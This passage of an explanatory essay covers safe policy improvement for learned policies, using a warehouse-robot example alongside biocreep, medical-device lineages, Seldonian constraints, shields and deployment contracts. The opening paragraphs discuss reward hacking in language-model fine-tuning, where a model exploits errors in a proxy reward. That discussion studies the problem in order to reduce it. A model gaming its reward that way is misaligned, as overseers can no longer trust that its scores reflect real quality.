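For the smaller Pythia model, they also compared resets with the weaker penalty that should have the same optimum. The two runs reached similar proxy rewards, as the theory predicts, but the run with resets had a significantly higher true reward.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the path training takes. Some answers sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the answer changes its score a lot. The quality of an answer probably doesn't change that abruptly, so a sharp peak is likely to be an error in the proxy. After the reward levels off in each round, further training moves the model to flatter regions, where they found the proxy was more accurate. The next round starts from there. Weakening the penalty gradually while keeping the original reference also helped, but less than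 resets.

The advantage of resets didn't fully carry over to a second task, following general instructions. Resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest of three models but worse for the other two. For the largest model, the win rate was 49.2% with resets and 52.8% with a fixed reference. A direct penalty on sharpness, with no reference model, did better than both, at 59.2%. The researchers also warn that a proxy could be wrong in a flat region, in which case favoring flatness might make reward hacking worse.

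So moving the baseline can improve the true reward, even though it weakens the formal limit on change. But the true reward here was the large model's score, so a harm that this score also did not reflect could have grown without showing up in the results.

### Biocreep

Medical researchers have worried about chains of comparisons for more than 20 years. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a set margin, which is the equivalent of the slack. A slightly worse treatment can pass such a trial, become the standard and serve as the comparison in the next trial. If this happens repeatedly, the standard treatment can gradually get worse, a decline called biocreep.

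The margins are often wide. Gladstone and Vach (2014) examined 174 trials in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. In trials where the outcome was success or failure, the standard treatment had an average success rate of 82%, and the median margin was ten percentage points. With those figures, three trials in a row could lower the success rate from 82% to 52% even if each new treatment stayed within its margin.

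They also estimated how often a treatment that passes is truly worse than the standard. Assuming that 69% of the treatments entering these trials are worse, a treatment that passed the median trial would have a 56% chance of being worse. If only half are worse to begin with, the average chance after passing is 36%. The trials filter out some bad treatments. But the study didn't follow successive trials, so it shows that the conditions for biocreep exist, not that treatments have declined.

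The error rate in each trial can also be higher than it looks. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because switching makes the two groups more alike. Something similar would happen in the warehouse if supervisors often overrode a bad new policy but the results were still logged under that policy.

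*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applied the idea to learned models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed letting companies update medical software under a plan agreed in advance, without a new review each time. The researchers simulated a company whose diagnostic model correctly identified about 79% of sick people and 79% of healthy people. An update passed if it was better on one of these measures and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

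Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Two updates in a row therefore made the model worse on both measures, even though either update alone could look like a reasonable trade. When the test compared each update only with the last approved model, about nine updates passed, and both measures ended near 72%. When the test compared each update with the original model, both measures stayed near 78%.

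### A family tree of surgical meshes

Nearly all medical devices in the US reach the market through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, the predicate, and rarely needs independent clinical evidence that the new device is safe. The new device can then be the predicate for another.

In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced these claims back from 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Of the 400 earlier devices they found, 97% descended from six meshes on sale before 1976, when the law didn't yet require proof of safety and effectiveness. A chain of comparisons can therefore run for 40 years without anyone having tested the first device.

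Three of the ancestors had been recalled for flaws in their design or materials that caused serious harm. By then, they had been on the market for up to five years, long enough to become predicates. About 16% of the recent meshes descended from at least one of them.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), published in JAMA, examined 156 devices of all kinds that had a Class I recall, the most serious type, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those devices (44%) had a predicate with its own Class I recall. Devices cleared on the basis of a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

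This is strong evidence that recalls cluster among related devices, but some of the effect may come from the type of device or the manufacturer rather than an inherited flaw. It also doesn't show that comparing devices is more dangerous than testing each one on its own. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, devices approved through the FDA's stricter process were 7.3 times as likely to have a Class I recall as 510(k) devices, probably because the stricter process is for riskier devices.

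### Do learned policies creep in the same way?

If a drug or policy can be accepted despite being slightly worse than the current standard, and then becomes the standard for the next comparison, the losses can add up.

Researchers often run a non-inferiority trial because a treatment is cheaper or easier to take, and they don't expect it to work better. A learning algorithm, by contrast, picks the policy with the highest estimated return, so its measured return is less likely to creep downwards. It could still do so if a company changes the policy for some other reason, such as cutting its computing costs. Harms outside the reward are more worrying for learned policies than for treatments, because searching for higher returns tends to make those harms worse, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed.

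The 510(k) process has no slack or failure probability. It compares designs more than results, so it is more like copying the old policy, as SPIBB does, than testing a new policy's return. A mesh can inherit a design flaw that nobody has noticed, much as the new robots kept cutting across the packing line. The 6.4 figure is not evidence of how quickly learned policies would go wrong, because a test on logged data at least measures how each new version performs.

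Software also changes much faster than drugs or meshes. Feng and colleagues think this makes biocreep a greater risk for learned models, because a company can propose an update every month. But software updates are much easier to undo. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, while surgeons can't quickly remove a mesh from thousands of patients. The warehouse owner can also keep the original policy and run it on a few shifts a month for comparison, whereas giving patients an outdated treatment for the same purpose may be unethical.

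### Comparing with the original

The simplest remedy is to test every new policy against the first baseline. The slack then can't accumulate, and the warehouse's floor stays at 88 after any number of updates. Thomas and colleagues did this in their experiments. Daedalus also keeps a list of every policy that has passed, including the original, and runs the one with the highest predicted performance, so it can return to an earlier version. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends a similar approach, with margins based partly on the original placebo-controlled trials.

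But a test against the original policy doesn't protect later gains. If the fleet's return has risen to 110, a policy that returns 89 would still pass. Feng and colleagues simulated a company whose updates improved at first, then alternated between worse and better. Both of the model's measures started near 70% and ended near 75% when the test used only the original model, compared with near 80% when it used the last approved one.

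Feng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each update with every version approved so far. This worked well in both simulations, but it slowed good updates. In a third simulation, the company retrained its model as data accumulated, so most updates were improvements. Averaged over the whole period, the model identified 82.5% of sick people under this rule, 84.0% when each update was tested only against the last approved version, and 92.2% when every update was approved without a test.

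If a company knows its options in advance, it can avoid the chain. Doctors looking for the shortest effective course of a treatment could test shorter and shorter courses against each other in successive trials, but *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* puts all the durations into one trial, which removes the risk of biocreep. The warehouse owner could do the same with speed limits for the robots, but not with policies that depend on logs nobody has collected yet.

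### Paying for more rounds

To keep the total chance of failure at 5% over 20 rounds, the owner can allow 0.25% in each. This stricter limit requires less than twice as many shifts per round. In the earlier example, confirming that a policy with a true return of 90 clears a floor of 88 took about 1,130 shifts with δ at 0.05. With δ at 0.0025, it takes about 2,050. For 1,000 rounds, each would need only about 3,250 shifts, because the bound depends on the logarithm of δ.

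The owner has to fix the number of rounds in advance, though, or the budget may run out. Feng and colleagues deal with this by limiting the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window, such as the last 15 rounds, so that the budget for old tests becomes available again. This controls errors within each window, but not indefinitely. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

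Collecting new data takes much longer. But if the owner reuses the test data, the results of one test influence which policy runs next and which candidate follows it, and the owner then tests that candidate on the same data. Daedalus avoids this by discarding its test data whenever it accepts a policy. At 2,050 new shifts per round, 20 rounds would take a single warehouse about 37 years. A company with 40 identical warehouses could pool their logs and finish in about 11 months.

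Thomas and colleagues preferred a version that keeps the old test data. They expected the resulting bias to be small compared with the caution already built into their bound, and the error rates they measured were far below 5%. That expectation seems reasonable for a few rounds on a simulated car, but it is harder to rely on over hundreds of rounds, because there are many more chances to find a policy that happens to suit the old data.

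Discarding old logs can also permanently remove an action from later policies. In the SPIBB example, the first update stopped the robots from waiting at the crossing, so waiting now has a baseline probability of zero and won't appear in the next logs. If the owner keeps only those logs, no later update can restore waiting, even if the crossing becomes busier and waiting becomes the best choice.

None of this accounting works if changes in the environment alter which policy is better. When Feng and colleagues simulated this, bad updates looked good at certain times, and the method that compares each update with all earlier versions approved some of them. On average, the model then did slightly worse than one that was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) concerns approval rules meant to control errors despite such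 changes.

The owner can also keep an absolute floor, for instance by rejecting any policy that can't be shown to return at least 88 under current conditions. If the warehouse became so crowded that the original policy would now earn only 70, a comparison with that policy would let the return fall. The floor would still require 88, but it might then reject every available policy, including the one in use.

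A floor on the return still doesn't account for crushed goods. To limit those, the owner has to measure the density ratio against the original policy in every round. If that ratio can never exceed 3, no later update can have the robots do anything more than three times as often as the first fleet did, even if that would be an improvement.

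## What has to be added before the guarantee supports a safety claim?

To call the new fleet safe, the warehouse owner has to say which harms the claim covers and how much of each is acceptable. Researchers have proposed several additions to the guarantee that help with this. Some need only a record of the harm, while others need a realistic simulator and a backup controller.

### Limits on named harms

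Once somebody records crushed goods, the owner can give them a separate limit instead of a price in points. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, set out a general way to do this. For each unwanted behavior, the user supplies a measure g, scaled so that anything above zero is unacceptable, and a permitted failure probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy this condition for every measure:

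Pr( g(returned policy) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Such algorithms are called "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. As in Thomas's 2015 method, the algorithm tests a single candidate on held-out data and returns "No Solution Found" if the candidate fails any test. Safe policy improvement is the special case in which the only unwanted behavior is a fall in the return.

In the warehouse, g could be the number of items crushed per shift minus 0.1. A policy that crushes 0.6 items a shift would then be unacceptable no matter how many deliveries it made.

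The researchers tried this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where the policy decides how much insulin to inject before a meal. An ordinary algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm tested for low blood sugar separately and never returned a policy that made it more common in 200 trials. It found improvements with one to five months of data.

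But the limit in this experiment was relative to the old policy. If a patient's old schedule caused dangerous lows every week, a new schedule that did the same would have passed. In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues used an absolute limit. They predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students and required the average errors for men and women to be within 0.05 grade points of each other. The same kind of test can therefore support a relative or an absolute claim, depending on which limit the user chooses.

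Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extended SPIBB, which copies the old policy wherever records are scarce, to several objectives at once:

Pr( for every objective, return of new policy > return of baseline − ζ ) > 1 − δ

The faster warehouse policy, with 115 deliveries and 0.4 collisions a shift, would fail this requirement because it doubles collisions. The user still chooses weights that determine what the algorithm tries to improve. If the weights are wrong, the algorithm may improve the wrong thing, but with high probability it won't make any listed objective worse by more than the slack. Adding objectives requires little extra data, since the error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of objectives.

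The experiments used 100 random grids in which an agent had to reach the far corner quickly without stepping into pits. An algorithm that maximized a weighted sum of the two objectives often did worse than the baseline on one of them, even with plenty of data. The multi-objective method kept its failure rate below the permitted 10%, as did a version of the 2015 test that checked each objective separately.

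They also used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The two objectives were survival and avoiding rare treatments, meaning those that doctors had given fewer than ten times to patients in a similar state.

| Policy | Estimated survival score | Estimated rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Aims only at survival, no limits | 97.7 | 27.6 |
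| Aims only at survival, with limits | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Aims at both, with limits | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The survival score can't exceed 100, so 97.7 would mean that almost everyone survived. That probably reflects how the score was estimated more than how well the treatment works. In 722 of the 750 patient states, doctors usually gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The policy without limits recommended them in 562 of those states, and the policy in the last row recommended them in 93. Satija and colleagues warn that none of this shows the policies are ready for use on patients.

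Rarity is also an imperfect measure of danger. When the researchers removed from the data every treatment given fewer than 100 times, the ordinary algorithm's survival score fell to 11.3, far below the doctors' score, so some of the rare treatments were evidently important.

### When the limit is absolute

A requirement to do no worse than the old policy on every objective can always be met, because the old policy itself meets it, but there may be no policy that meets an absolute limit. Satija and colleagues explain how to check such a limit with SPIBB, by adding the predicted change to the old policy's performance, subtracting an allowance for error and comparing the result with the limit.

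Suppose the old fleet has 0.2 collisions a shift, the model predicts 0.08 fewer under the new policy, and the allowance is 0.03. The owner can guarantee that there will be at most 0.15 collisions a shift. The new policy would pass if the limit were 0.15, but a limit of 0.1 would produce "no solution found", even though the new policy might well be better than the old one.

The rarer the harm, the more data the check needs. To show with 95% confidence that a policy has at most one collision in 1,000 runs, the owner would need about 3,000 runs of that policy with no collisions. If the owner used reweighted runs of the old policy instead, they would usually need more. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the usual methods for estimating a new policy's costs from logs "highly unstable" and proposes a learning algorithm that avoids them.

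Another problem arises if the harm has never happened, because the logs then contain no examples of it. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) makes up for the missing examples with a written description of the constraint, sometimes adding up to 100 unsafe examples from elsewhere. This seems sensible, since people can often describe an accident they have never seen, but the policy then depends on how well the description fits the real danger.

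The same kind of test can apply to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses data reserved for this test to compute an upper bound on a trained model's unsafe behavior, and returns no model if the bound is too high.

A limit on a named harm does nothing about harms that nobody has named. Thomas and colleagues state plainly that their framework doesn't address undesirable behavior the user never considered. One response is to combine it with a limit on how far the policy may move from the old one. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives a common form of this combination:

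maximize expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ κ and distance from logged behavior ≤ ε

Here κ is an absolute limit on the named harm. The limit on distance also gives some protection against harms that aren't named if it restricts density ratios, as the c-fold bound does. Limits that use looser measures of distance may not give this protection.

### Shields

Because SPIBB takes the old policy's safety for granted, Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions before the algorithm optimizes anything. Researchers usually build shields from a known model of the environment. Galesloot and colleagues build theirs from the logs:

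1. The user marks some states as unsafe, such as a robot having hit someone, and others as targets, such as a completed delivery.
2. For each possible transition from one state to another, the method estimates a probability from the logs and puts an interval around it.
3. For each action, it computes the worst-case risk of not reaching a target safely. This calculation uses the worst probabilities within the intervals but assumes the safest available choices afterwards.
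4. It blocks every action whose worst-case risk reaches a threshold θ.
5. It removes the blocked actions from the old policy and divides their probability equally among the remaining ones.
6. It runs SPIBB with this filtered policy as the baseline, and the new policy can't use blocked actions either.

With N records of an action in a state, the margin on each side of an estimated probability is:

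√( ln(2/δ′) / (2N) )

Here δ′ is the failure probability for the whole model divided by the number of possible transitions. If the warehouse has 500 possible transitions and the owner accepts a 10% chance that some interval is wrong, δ′ is 0.0002.

At the crossing where SPIBB kept the robots cutting across the packing line in 0.5% of visits, the logs contain 700 records of waiting, 295 of going the long way round and five of cutting across. The margins are about 8, 12 and 96 percentage points respectively. If waiting and going round never led to a collision, their worst-case risks are about 8% and 12%, so both pass a 20% threshold. Cutting across fails, and would have failed even if all five robots had arrived unharmed.

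SPIBB kept the current policy's probability of taking the action because there were too few records to justify changing it. The shield blocks the action for the same reason. Blocking is a clear improvement when an unfamiliar action might be dangerous, but it can also remove a useful action that the old operators rarely needed.

The statistical guarantee is that, with probability at least 90% in this example, no allowed action has a true risk above the threshold if the robot makes the safest choices afterwards. But the robot may not make those choices. Suppose it passes ten crossings, each with a perfectly safe route and a shortcut that has a 15% risk of collision. Every shortcut is allowed under the 20% threshold because the robot could take the safe route at every later crossing. A robot that takes all ten shortcuts has about an 80% chance of a collision.

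The researchers deliberately disregard past risk to keep the calculation tractable, so the threshold limits the risk of each choice but not of a whole run. An owner who wants at most one collision in 1,000 runs needs a further test.

The performance guarantee changes too, because it now compares the new policy with the filtered baseline. If the shield removes a risky but profitable shortcut, the new policy may earn less than the old fleet did. This seems acceptable for a safety claim, but the owner should know about it.

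### How well did the shields work?

Galesloot and colleagues tested shields on four simulated problems:

- randomly generated environments with 50 states, some of which were traps
- Wet Chicken, the river with the waterfall
- Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes
- a small version of Pacman with two ghosts and about 118,000 states

They added a shield to SPIBB and to DUIPI, a method that lowers the estimated value of actions with uncertain results. The threshold was 1% in Pacman and 20% in the other problems. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average return across all runs and across the worst ten.

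The shielded methods generally did better than the unshielded ones on both measures with small datasets, but the two tended to reach similar returns with large ones. The difference was greatest in Pacman, where the worst 1% of runs with a shield beat the average without one at every dataset size.

In Frozen Lake, the shielded methods learned to avoid the holes from small datasets, but they didn't reach the goal. The unshielded methods also failed to reach the goal, and they took unsafe actions. In the random environments, the shielded methods' average return started slightly below zero, which means some of their policies still fell into traps. Many actions there carry some risk of leading to a trap, so a completely safe policy may not exist.

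These are good results, but they measure safety only indirectly. Unsafe states had negative rewards in all four problems, and the researchers judged safety by the return. A negative return shows that a policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state, but a policy with a positive return may sometimes reach one too.

More data also weakened the filter in some of the problems. The intervals narrowed, so more actions passed the fixed threshold and the filtered baseline earned less. A threshold that works well with little data may be too permissive with a lot, so the user may need to lower it as the logs grow.

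To use the method, someone has to specify in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, though not how likely those transitions are. Crushed goods can't be labelled unsafe until somebody records them. If nobody lists "the robot tips over" as a possible result of fast cornering, the model gives it a probability of zero, even when there are few records.

Every state also needs at least one action that meets the threshold. Where there is none, the researchers allow the least dangerous action and any others that are nearly as safe. This keeps the robot moving, but the threshold no longer limits the risk in those states.

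### A declared risk tolerance

A user who can't map all the states may still be able to say how much of a measured harm is acceptable. *Conformal Policy Control* takes that tolerance, α, and works out how far a new policy may move from a safe one. It doesn't need a model of the environment, and the user can train the new policy in any way. The method then works like this:

1. Run the safe policy and record a loss for each action, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.
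2. Choose a small cap β. Wherever the new policy's probability for an action exceeds β times the safe policy's, cut it to that amount, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. Estimate the capped policy's expected loss by reweighting the recorded losses. Add an allowance for the next case, as though it would cause the largest possible loss.
4. Raise β in steps, and keep the last value before the estimate exceeds α.
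5. To act, draw a proposed action from one of the two policies and accept or reject it at random, so that the accepted actions follow the capped policy.

Suppose robots take a shortcut on 10% of trips under the old policy and would take it on 80% under the new one. The shortcut causes a collision 5% of the time and other routes cause none, so the collision rate is 0.5% of trips under the old policy and would be 4% under the new one. If the owner tolerates 2% and we ignore the allowance for the next case, β is 4/3 and the robots take the shortcut on 40% of trips.

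In this example, rescaling makes the robots take the shortcut four times as often as before, although β is only 4/3. This means β isn't the density-ratio limit that bounds uncounted harm, so an owner who also wants to limit crushed goods should check the final density ratio.

The proven bound is:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the chosen cap would change if one data point were replaced. If the cap is stable, the expected loss can exceed α only slightly. The proof uses exact weights, which are impractical to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

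The bound also averages over datasets. With α at 2%, the method could return policies with a 1% collision rate for nine datasets in ten and 11% for the tenth, and still meet the bound. A user who wants protection against an unlucky dataset also needs a high-probability test, which would be more cautious. The bound averages over situations too, so it can hide a high risk in one of them.

### Three tests of the tolerance

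The researchers first tested the statistical method behind the calibration on medical answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They split each answer into claims and removed those with low confidence scores. The loss, which was the share of remaining claims that were false, stayed at or below the target at every tolerance they tried, and the method kept at least as many true claims as competing methods did.

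The second test used three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. A program had to choose which records to learn from, and an artificial rule put some off limits. With a tolerance of 20%, the method kept violations at the target while the program's predictions improved. In some cases, the predictions were better than without any control, probably because the program wasted less effort on records it couldn't use.

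In the third, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. Control reduced this share, and moderate control slightly improved the best results.

"Moderate" here meant a tolerance above 60%. That is reasonable when a failure only wastes a computer evaluation, but a warehouse would not accept it for collisions. The experiments show that the method can hold risk to a chosen level, but they don't test it on the rare, serious harms for which people most want a safety guarantee.

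The method also needs a starting policy whose true expected loss is already at most α. *Conformal Policy Control* suggests that this is a weak assumption, because users who know little can choose a loose tolerance. But if the warehouse owner sets α at 0.2 collisions a shift because the old fleet causes that many, the limit is again a comparison with the old fleet. It supports a safety claim only if the owner has another reason to think 0.2 is acceptable.

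*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly requires a starting policy already known to be safe. Its algorithm runs that policy while it estimates unknown costs, and only then tries others. Both methods can extend safety from one policy to another, but only if the first is already safe.

### Conditions on deployment

All the tests so far happen before anyone relies on the new policy. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that a good score on historical data isn't evidence that a policy will improve care. Zhao describes six stages of evidence:

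1. Check that the states, actions and rewards make clinical sense.
2. Check that the records can support the comparison.
3. Estimate the policy's value, with its uncertainty.
4. Look for plausible conditions under which it fails.
5. Test it in real use.
6. Keep monitoring it after launch.

Safe policy improvement belongs mainly to the third stage. Zhao describes the caution built into offline algorithms as evidence about statistical behavior, "not a certificate of clinical safety". The ladder's first stage also rules out shortcuts such as relying only on a large negative reward to prevent a treatment from being given to patients who must never receive it, because an optimized policy can still give the treatment if other rewards outweigh the penalty.

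Real use can begin with a silent trial, in which the policy makes recommendations but nobody acts on them. In the warehouse, this trial would show, without crushing any boxes, that the new policy recommends taking corners faster. A few robots might then follow the policy while someone inspects the goods. With flimsy boxes, 20 such shifts would produce about 12 crushed items, compared with two under the old policy.

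A small trial can catch a common harm that the reward leaves out, if someone looks for it, but it can't rule out a fire that happens once in 100,000 shifts.

People also change the policy they are testing. If doctors override some of its recommendations, the hospital is testing a combination of doctors and software. Zhao recommends recording the overrides and the outcomes for different groups of patients, and deciding in advance what would trigger a review or a return to the old policy. A hospital should require more evidence beforehand when a mistake would be harder to undo, so a reminder message is a better candidate for cautious experimentation than a drug.

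### A contract for deployment

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek et al., 2026) turns some of these conditions into a formal contract for industrial plants. The contract specifies the operating conditions the policy must handle, the highest acceptable failure rate under them, a permitted error rate for the certification, and a fallback controller. By default, a policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the specified operating conditions, and the permitted error rate for the certification is 10%.

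One method stress-tests the policy in a simulator, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. A trained model uses the results to score the risk that the policy is unsafe. The method adds a safety margin to this score, based on how far the model underestimated the danger for about 500 other policies. It approves the policy if the score is low enough with the margin, and rejects it if the score is too high even without the margin. Otherwise it abstains, and the fallback controller runs the plant.

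The method was tested on a simulated paper mill and a standard simulated chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of the 14 alternatives. Without the option to withhold a decision, its average rose to 16.4%.

The formal guarantee is that at most 10% of all policies considered will be both approved and unsafe. This is weaker than it may look, because if the method approved only one policy in ten, every approved policy could be unsafe. The permitted failure probability in safe policy improvement has the same weakness.

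The definition of failure is also a problem because it combines broken limits, worst-case results and recovery time into a single weighted score. A faster recovery can therefore make up for more violations, which separate limits are supposed to prevent.

The results depend heavily on how well the contract matches reality. The share of unsafe approvals rose to 7.2% when conditions departed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they departed by 30%. With continued recalibration, the share at 30% was 9.2%. The researchers recommend running new policies silently at first and checking the simulator against the real plant.

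The fallback that runs when the system abstains isn't guaranteed to be safe. A controller of the same general type had an unsafe rate of 11.2% in the paper's tests. Abstaining is useful only if the fallback is acceptable, so a safety claim needs separate evidence that it is.

### What if the old policy fails the limit?

An absolute limit can prevent an improvement and so cause extra injuries. In the earlier example, a limit of 0.1 collisions a shift ruled out a policy with 0.15 and left the old fleet running at 0.2. Returning "No Solution Found" has the same effect whenever it leaves a bad policy running.

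This is a serious objection, but the limit causes this problem only because the owner applies it to the new policy and exempts the old one. If the limit applied to both, neither could run, and the owner would have to look for another policy, such as running the robots at half speed. If that gave 60 deliveries and 0.05 collisions a shift, the return would fall from 90 to 57.5, but the fleet would meet the limit.

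Sometimes there is no safe fallback. If a hospital's current policy for treating sepsis fails a standard, the hospital can't stop treating sepsis, because doing nothing would probably kill more patients. It should use the least harmful policy available, even if that policy also fails the standard.

A reasonable rule is to choose a policy that meets the limit if one exists. If none does and the activity has to continue, the replacement should do no worse than the old policy on each named harm. Satija and colleagues' method suits the second case because it can always return the old policy. The shield similarly allows the least dangerous action in a state where no action meets the threshold.

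The owner could then truthfully say that the new fleet causes fewer collisions than the old one, but not that it is safe. Calling it safe would suggest that the work is finished, when the owner still has a reason to look for something better because the fleet doesn't meet the limit.

The exception could still become permanent. An owner who is always allowed to run the least bad policy has less reason to pay for better brakes, and can easily claim that nothing better is available. A deadline for meeting the limit would help, and so would having someone other than the owner decide whether the activity has to continue.

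It also matters whether a policy failed the test because it is dangerous or because there was too little data. After 1,000 runs without a collision, the owner can be 95% confident only that the collision rate is below about three in 1,000, so a policy that meets a limit of one in 1,000 would still fail. More data would eventually get that policy approved, but wouldn't help a dangerous one.

### Gaps and additions

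| Gap in the guarantee | Addition | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains in one outcome can pay for harm in another | A separate limit on each named harm | Records of the harm and enough data to test the limit | Harms nobody has named |
| The average can hide people who end up worse off | A limit on the harm rate | Data on individual outcomes under both policies | How much each person loses, and who bears the permitted harm |
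| The old policy may take dangerous actions | A shield on both the old and the new policy | Labeled unsafe states, a list of possible transitions and an attainable threshold | Risk that builds up over a run |
| The guarantee sets no absolute level of risk | A declared risk tolerance | A measured loss and a starting policy already within the tolerance | High risk in particular situations or after unlucky data |
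| Harms may be missing from the reward | A density-ratio limit against the original policy, and inspected trials | States that record what causes the harm, and people who look for damage | Harms the old policy already caused, and disasters too rare for a trial |
| Real conditions may differ from the logs | Stress tests, abstention, monitoring and a fallback | A realistic simulator and a fallback with its own safety evidence | Conditions nobody tested |
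| The old policy may fail the absolute limit | A temporary exception for a less harmful policy | Proof that no available policy meets the limit and that the activity can't stop | Whether the exception ever ends |
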